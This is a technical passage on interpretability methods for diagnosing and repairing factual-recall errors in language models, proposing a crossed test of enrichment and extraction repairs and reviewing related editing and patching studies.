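The training on translated talks in effect tested a diagnosis by repairing the model. If a fault in one component caused an error, repairing that component should correct the error.

However, a change can correct an answer without fixing the cause of the error. Suppose a model gives "Toronto" as the capital of Canada, and a tester adds a large vector pointing toward "Ottawa" after the last layer. This corrects the answer whether enrichment failed, extraction failed or the model never stored the fact. A repair supports a diagnosis only if it works and other changes don't.

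### The crossed test

A tester who suspects weak enrichment can check by restoring the enriched subject vector. If the diagnosis is right, this should correct the error, while an equally strong change elsewhere should not. The model's correct answers to other questions should stay correct.

The comparison with other places matters because random noise alone can reverse a fragile error, as it did in more than half of Yu and colleagues' trials on extraction errors. Checking the correct answers guards against repairs that simply favor common answers or damage other facts.

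A stricter version applies two repairs to two kinds of error. If the diagnoses are right, the results should look like this:

| Change to the model | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore enrichment | Mostly corrected | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Restore extraction | Mostly unchanged | Mostly corrected | Mostly unchanged |
| Make an equally strong change elsewhere | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |

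Using both repairs shows whether one kind of error is just easier to correct. Suppose the enrichment repair corrects 45% of enrichment errors and 15% of extraction errors, while the extraction repair corrects 20% and 50%. For each kind of error, we can subtract the success rate of the other repair from that of the matching one, then add the two differences:

C = (45 − 20) + (50 − 15) = 60 points

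If both repairs instead corrected 40% of enrichment errors and 60% of extraction errors, C would be zero. The extraction repair would look successful on its own, but the other repair would correct just as many extraction errors.

The repairs must restore a normal signal without exceeding it. An enrichment repair that triples the strength of "Ottawa" in the subject vector could make up for weak extraction, and so correct extraction errors too. Similarly, an extraction repair that copies the attention output from a successful run could correct enrichment errors, because that output already contains "Ottawa". C would then be low even if the original diagnoses were right.

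None of the repairs in the earlier sections passes this test. The experiment with the two multilingual vectors comes closest, but the recall vector improved conversion almost as much as the translation vector did. Back-patching and layer contrast weren't tested separately on errors with different causes.

### A fine-tuning repair with a term for each stage

Yu and colleagues designed a repair to follow from their own diagnosis. They fine-tuned the three models whose errors they had sorted, Llama-2 7B chat, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, with this loss:

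L = L(text) − λ · Σ log p_m(y) − λ · Σ log [p_a(y) / p_a(y′)]

Here y is the first token of the true answer and y′ is the model's wrong answer. L(text) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the question followed by its true answer. The logit lens gives p_m(y), the probability of y in an MLP layer's output, and p_a(y) and p_a(y′), the probabilities of y and y′ in an attention layer's output. The sums run over a chosen range of layers, and λ sets the weight of the two added terms. The reported results use λ = 1.

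Suppose that in one layer the MLP output gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.001, while the attention output gives "Ottawa" 0.02 and "Toronto" 0.10. The MLP term is −log 0.001 = 6.9, and the attention term is −log(0.02/0.10) = 1.6. Training reduces the MLP term by raising the probability of "Ottawa" in the MLP output, and the attention term by raising the probability of "Ottawa" relative to "Toronto" in the attention output. The attention term can also fall without better retrieval of the right answer. If the probability of "Toronto" drops to 0.01 while "Ottawa" stays at 0.02, the term falls to −0.7.

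The team trained each model on questions from Natural Questions and TruthfulQA that it had answered wrongly. To measure how many errors the training corrected, they tested the model on versions of these questions that GPT-4 had reworded. They also checked how many of the model's originally correct answers stayed correct. The table shows the results for Llama-2.

| Method | Accuracy on reworded errors, Natural Questions | Accuracy on reworded errors, TruthfulQA | Correct answers kept, Natural Questions | Correct answers kept, TruthfulQA |
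|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the added terms | 47.6% | 48.2% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.8% | 44.1% | 82.3% | 96.5% |
| MEND | 39.8% | 33.7% | 86.9% | 40.5% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 27.5% | 36.8% | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| DoLa | 27.0% | 43.4% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

MEND uses a trained network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into more targeted edits, here in the last three MLP layers.

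On Natural Questions, the added terms beat plain fine-tuning by 5.8 points for Llama-2, 9.0 for Pythia and 9.4 for GPT-J, and preserved more correct answers in all three models. Simply training harder would probably have damaged more of those answers. On TruthfulQA, the added terms also corrected more errors, but preserved slightly fewer correct answers in Llama-2 and Pythia.

The fine-tuning repair is much weaker evidence for the diagnosis, mainly because the training data contains the true answers. A model that never stored a fact could learn it during fine-tuning and then answer the reworded question, so the repair could correct encoding failures as well as recall failures. The results also don't include the original model's score on the reworded questions, which would show how many errors the new wording corrected without training.

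The choice of layers is another problem. The diagnosis places enrichment errors in lower MLP layers, but both added terms apply to layers 20 to 25, in models with 28 or 32 layers. The team chose this range because the MLP and attention outputs there contained the most information about the true answer, and they don't report results for other ranges. Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers, so the repair isn't confined to either suspected stage.

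Most importantly, Yu and colleagues don't split their results into enrichment and extraction errors. A crossed test would train one copy of the model with only the MLP term of the loss and another with only the attention term, then test both on errors already sorted by type. The loss allows this, and they have released their code and data.

Their explanation of the other methods' results suggests that the better method depends on the benchmark. They attribute many Natural Questions errors to missing knowledge and many TruthfulQA errors to choosing a tempting false answer over a true one. In all three models, MEND, which edits MLP layers, did better than DoLa on Natural Questions and worse on TruthfulQA.

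But this comparison tests the two methods on two datasets, not on two diagnosed kinds of error. Only MEND learned from the true answers. The scoring also differed: the models had to write an answer for Natural Questions, but for TruthfulQA they only had to give the true option the highest likelihood. These differences could produce the pattern even if the two datasets contained the same mix of enrichment and extraction errors.

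### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Researchers have often supported a claim about where a fact is stored by editing that place and checking that the answer changes. If this reasoning is sound, edits should work better where causal tracing finds more information about the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly.

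Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP layer so that the subject leads to a new answer. In one example, the aim is to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. The team tried each edit separately at nine layers and scored it as

rewrite score = [p_after(new answer) − p_before(new answer)] / [1 − p_before(new answer)]

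If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.97, the score is 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97.

They compared this with the share of lost probability that tracing recovers when it restores the MLP outputs around the same layer:

tracing effect = [p_restored(true answer) − p_noised(true answer)] / [p_clean(true answer) − p_noised(true answer)]

For instance, if noise cuts the probability of "Spain" from 0.80 to 0.10 and restoration raises it to 0.45, the effect is the 0.35 recovered divided by the 0.70 lost, or 0.5.

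At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME almost always works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the team also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening a correct answer. In these comparisons, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

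One of the largest improvements, about 3 points, came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which an edit has to make the model produce the true answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing was less informative when the edit strengthened a correct answer without noise, which is closer to an ordinary repair.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, which needn't be the best place to change the answer. An edit in one layer can override information that accumulated over several others, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. The model recalled all 652 facts in the study correctly, so the study doesn't test whether locating a fault would help to repair a wrong answer.

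### Edits that carry over to other questions

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that some ways of locating a fact are more useful than others. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the output. The team argues that this favors components used to extract many different facts, so an edit may change how the model retrieves an answer without changing the stored information.

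They looked instead for the MLP layers that enrich the subject. For athletes, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the athlete's sport rises fastest. For CounterFact, they first identified the components that extract the answer, then chose the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

The experiments fine-tuned only the selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to replace true facts with false ones. One experiment changed the sport recalled for 16 or 64 athletes. The enrichment layers, the components chosen by tracing and most of the randomly chosen controls had the same number of trainable weights.

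The team then tested the edits with multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the editing prompts. After edits to the enrichment layers, the model chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than after edits to any other selection. However, the advantage was small when the team reassigned every player of one sport to golf.

Next, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the original facts about those athletes after edits to the components chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the enrichment layers. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in early layers after the tracing-based edits, which suggests those edits left much of the stored information intact.

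This is consistent with the result from Hase and colleagues, who tested edits mainly on the original prompt. They found the same lack of connection with reworded prompts, but a reworded prompt still elicits the answer in much the same form. Edits to many components can change that answer, but fewer components may affect how the model answers multiple-choice questions or what it does after retraining.

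A repair aimed at enrichment should likewise be tested in several formats. If the repaired model completes "The capital of Canada is" correctly but still chooses Toronto from a list, the repair may have changed only one of the ways the model reaches the answer. Even a repair that passes these tests doesn't show why recall originally failed, because Guo and colleagues replaced facts the models already knew.

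### Giving the control its own best repair

A random component of the same size is a fair control only if the repair also suits it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrates this with inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to attention-head outputs to make answers more truthful.

One experiment used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions from TruthfulQA. The method selects the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then builds a vector for each head from the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers. This worked much better on the selected heads than on 16 random sets of 16 heads, which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads matter for truthfulness.

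They then trained a separate edit for each set of heads. They optimized the direction of the added vector, and let its strength vary with the input, to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. With these better edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as similar training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 heads picked at random were also about as effective when edited alone, although none of them had high probe accuracy.

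The first comparison favored the selected heads because the method used the same information to select the heads and to build their vectors. A head with a weak difference between true and false answers gets a noisy vector, so editing that head may fail because the vector is poor. A fair control needs the same training data and the same number of attempts to tune its settings.

A trained edit can introduce a new behavior almost anywhere in a model, whether or not the edited component normally contributes to it. A successful edit at the selected heads therefore doesn't show that truthfulness is located there. The result also doesn't rule out a special role for those heads in ordinary answers, and they had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

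Copying a vector from the model's own successful run is a better test of a diagnosis than training a new vector, because the copied vector is less likely to create behavior the model didn't have. However, it can still carry the answer into the failed run.

Even opposite changes can raise the same score. Gao changed the rescaling step just before the output in Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often the model scored the true TruthfulQA option highest:

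| Change to the final rescaling | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Removed | 22.5% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 22.4% |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 22.4% |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 23.9% |

If both weakening and strengthening a component improve the score, the improvement can't show that the component was originally too strong or too weak. The gains are also smaller than the uncertainty of about 3 points that Gao gives for such scores. Multiplying the rescaled vector by one number should multiply every logit equally, which leaves the top next token unchanged but can alter the comparison of whole answers. (Gao also reports small changes in the ranks, so the intervention may have had another effect.)

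Gao also tried to predict whether DoLa or contrastive activation addition (CAA) would better repair each model. CAA adds a vector for the average difference between truthful and untruthful prompts. It worked better in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while DoLa worked better in Qwen2.5-7B, though not by a statistically significant margin. Gao argues that DoLa steadily improves relative to CAA as more of a model's correct answers first appear in the final layer. But the trend isn't steady even across these three models, because Llama has far more such answers than Mistral, yet CAA's lead was larger in Llama.

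CAA's scores may also be too high. Gao built the CAA vectors from 256 TruthfulQA pairs and reports results on all 817 questions, apparently including those used to build the vectors.

### How the tools can mislead

#### Reading early layers

The logit lens is hard to trust in the early layers partly because later layers may add a similar vector to every prompt. The model's output step is trained on vectors that include this addition, so it can decode earlier vectors into the wrong words. Belrose and colleagues also found that, from certain layers onwards, a few numbers in the vectors vary far more than the rest. Two of these emerge at layer 4 in Pythia 12B.

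*Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens in a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens of text. After the first layer, the logit lens predicted the next token correctly 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the seventh layer, these rose to 10.8% and 19.0%. At the output, both reached 39.0%. The figures cover all kinds of tokens, not just factual recall, but they show how much predictive information the logit lens can miss.

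Different lenses can also suggest opposite biases. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the tuned lens mostly gives very common words in the early layers, while most of the logit lens's top words fall outside the thousand most common. The logit lens probably gives these less common words because most of the vocabulary is outside that group. The paper's checks found no sign that the tuned lens's training produced the common words.

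When Gao tested Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers that never reach the top ten before the last layer was almost the same under both lenses. But the published averages imply that the remaining answers first appear around layer 8 with the tuned lens and around layer 23 with the other lens. A diagnosis that depends on when an answer appears could therefore change with the choice of lens, even when the totals are similar.

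The loss that Yu and colleagues used for their repair directly rewards MLP outputs that look correct under the logit lens, so a better lens reading after training would not be independent evidence that enrichment had improved. Testing for that improvement would require another probe and new questions.

#### Choosing the noise

Patching results depend on how the tester corrupts the run, which is why the middle-layer peak shrank when Zhang and Nanda swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise. Noise can produce a vector unlike anything the model normally receives, so restoring some of the original activations may help for reasons unrelated to the particular fact.

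It is unclear how much noise Yu and colleagues used in the patching that supports the enrichment and extraction labels. In the main text, they give its standard deviation as three times that of the input embeddings. In the appendix, they give it as 1, nearly seven times the value of about 0.15 that they attribute to Meng and colleagues. They also describe adding noise to the subject's tokens in the main text, but mention only the first of these tokens in the appendix.

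A tester could check whether the contrast between the two error types depends on the choice of noise by repeating the patching with other subjects' names and several noise levels.

#### Removing a component

Later components may compensate for an ablated one. McGrath and colleagues described this problem in 2023, and Chughtai and colleagues avoided it by removing only a head's direct contribution to the logits.

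Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Ottawa", but later heads add 2 more than usual when a tester removes it. The logit then falls by only 1, so the head looks unimportant even though it contributed 3 in the original run. Later layers can also offset a repair. If the repair adds 3 and later layers subtract 2, the answer may stay wrong even though the tester repaired the right component.

Measuring both a repair's direct contribution and its total effect helps the tester detect compensation in later layers, which may be present if the direct contribution is large but the total effect is small. Holding those layers fixed would show what the repair does without their response. That condition is artificial, though, so the ordinary run still matters for judging whether the repair works.

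#### Activating an unused pathway

Patching only part of a vector can change the answer through a pathway that neither original run used, a concern Makelov and colleagues raised in 2023.

Suppose the test involves two numbers in a vector. The first is −1 in the failed run and 1 in the successful run, but it has no effect on the output. The second is 0 in both runs, though the model would answer "Ottawa" if it were 1.

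The tester copies only the part of the vector that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). To match the successful run in that direction, the patch adds 1 to both numbers:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "Ottawa", although that number was zero in both original runs. Copying the whole vector would give (1, 0) and leave the answer wrong. The apparent repair therefore comes from combining a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the answer, with a pathway through the second number that neither original run used.

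The reply to this objection is that networks often spread information over several directions, so a useful direction can include parts that have no effect alone. A patch that works through such a mixture isn't necessarily misleading. In this example, though, we know the second number played no part in the successful run. Testers can look for this problem by copying the whole vector and by checking whether the patched values also occur in ordinary successful runs.

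### A protocol for the crossed test

The following test is for facts that a model can recall under some conditions but not others.

1. **Choose the facts.** Find facts that the model gives correctly, without answer options, under one prompt and wrongly under another. Use relations with many possible answers to limit lucky guesses, and grade the whole answer. Split the facts into two halves, keeping all prompts about the same subject in one half. The first half is for choosing settings and the second is for testing.

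2. **Label the errors before repairing them.** Measure whether the correct attribute appears at the subject with both a suitable lens and a probe trained on other subjects. Compare it with attributes of unrelated subjects, since a common city may rank highly by chance. Set aside errors on which the two methods disagree. Aim for at least 200 enrichment errors and 200 extraction errors in the test half.

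3. **Restore enrichment.** Copy the vector at the subject's last token from a successful prompt into the failed one, at the same layer. The text up to the end of the name must differ between the prompts, or the vectors will already be identical. In the successful prompt, the relation should come after the name, so that the model can't have selected the requested attribute yet.

4. **Restore extraction.** Take a wording that works and use it to ask about a different subject. For an error about Canada, this could be a question about the capital of Australia. Copy the vector at the last position, just before extraction begins, into the failed prompt. It should contain the request for a capital but not "Ottawa". If the patched model answers "Canberra", the vector came from too late a layer.

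5. **Run the controls.** Make changes of the same length at other layers and positions, and add random vectors of that length at the repaired places. Also copy a subject vector from another country. If Australia's vector corrects the answer about Canada, the repair doesn't depend on restoring the right subject. Each control should get the same search for its best layer as the repair it is compared with.

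6. **Test once on the second half.** Apply both repairs, each with one fixed setting, to every error and to questions that the model already answers correctly. Record complete answers, then repeat the test with new wordings and multiple-choice questions.

7. **Compare the repairs.** Calculate C from the four correction rates and report it with the results for the controls and the correct answers. With 200 errors of each kind and the rates in the invented example, C would be 60 points, with a 95% margin of error of at most about 15 points.

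The results support the distinction between enrichment and extraction errors if C is clearly positive, the controls have little effect and the model loses few correct answers. If C is close to zero, the labels may be wrong, or the repairs may affect both stages. The "Canberra" check and the controls can help separate these possibilities.

The extraction repair restores information about the relation, so it could miss errors in which the heads attend too weakly to the subject. To check for these errors, a tester could copy the attention weights from a successful run without changing the vectors that the heads read. The test can't cover facts that the model never recalls under any prompt, because there is no successful run to copy from.
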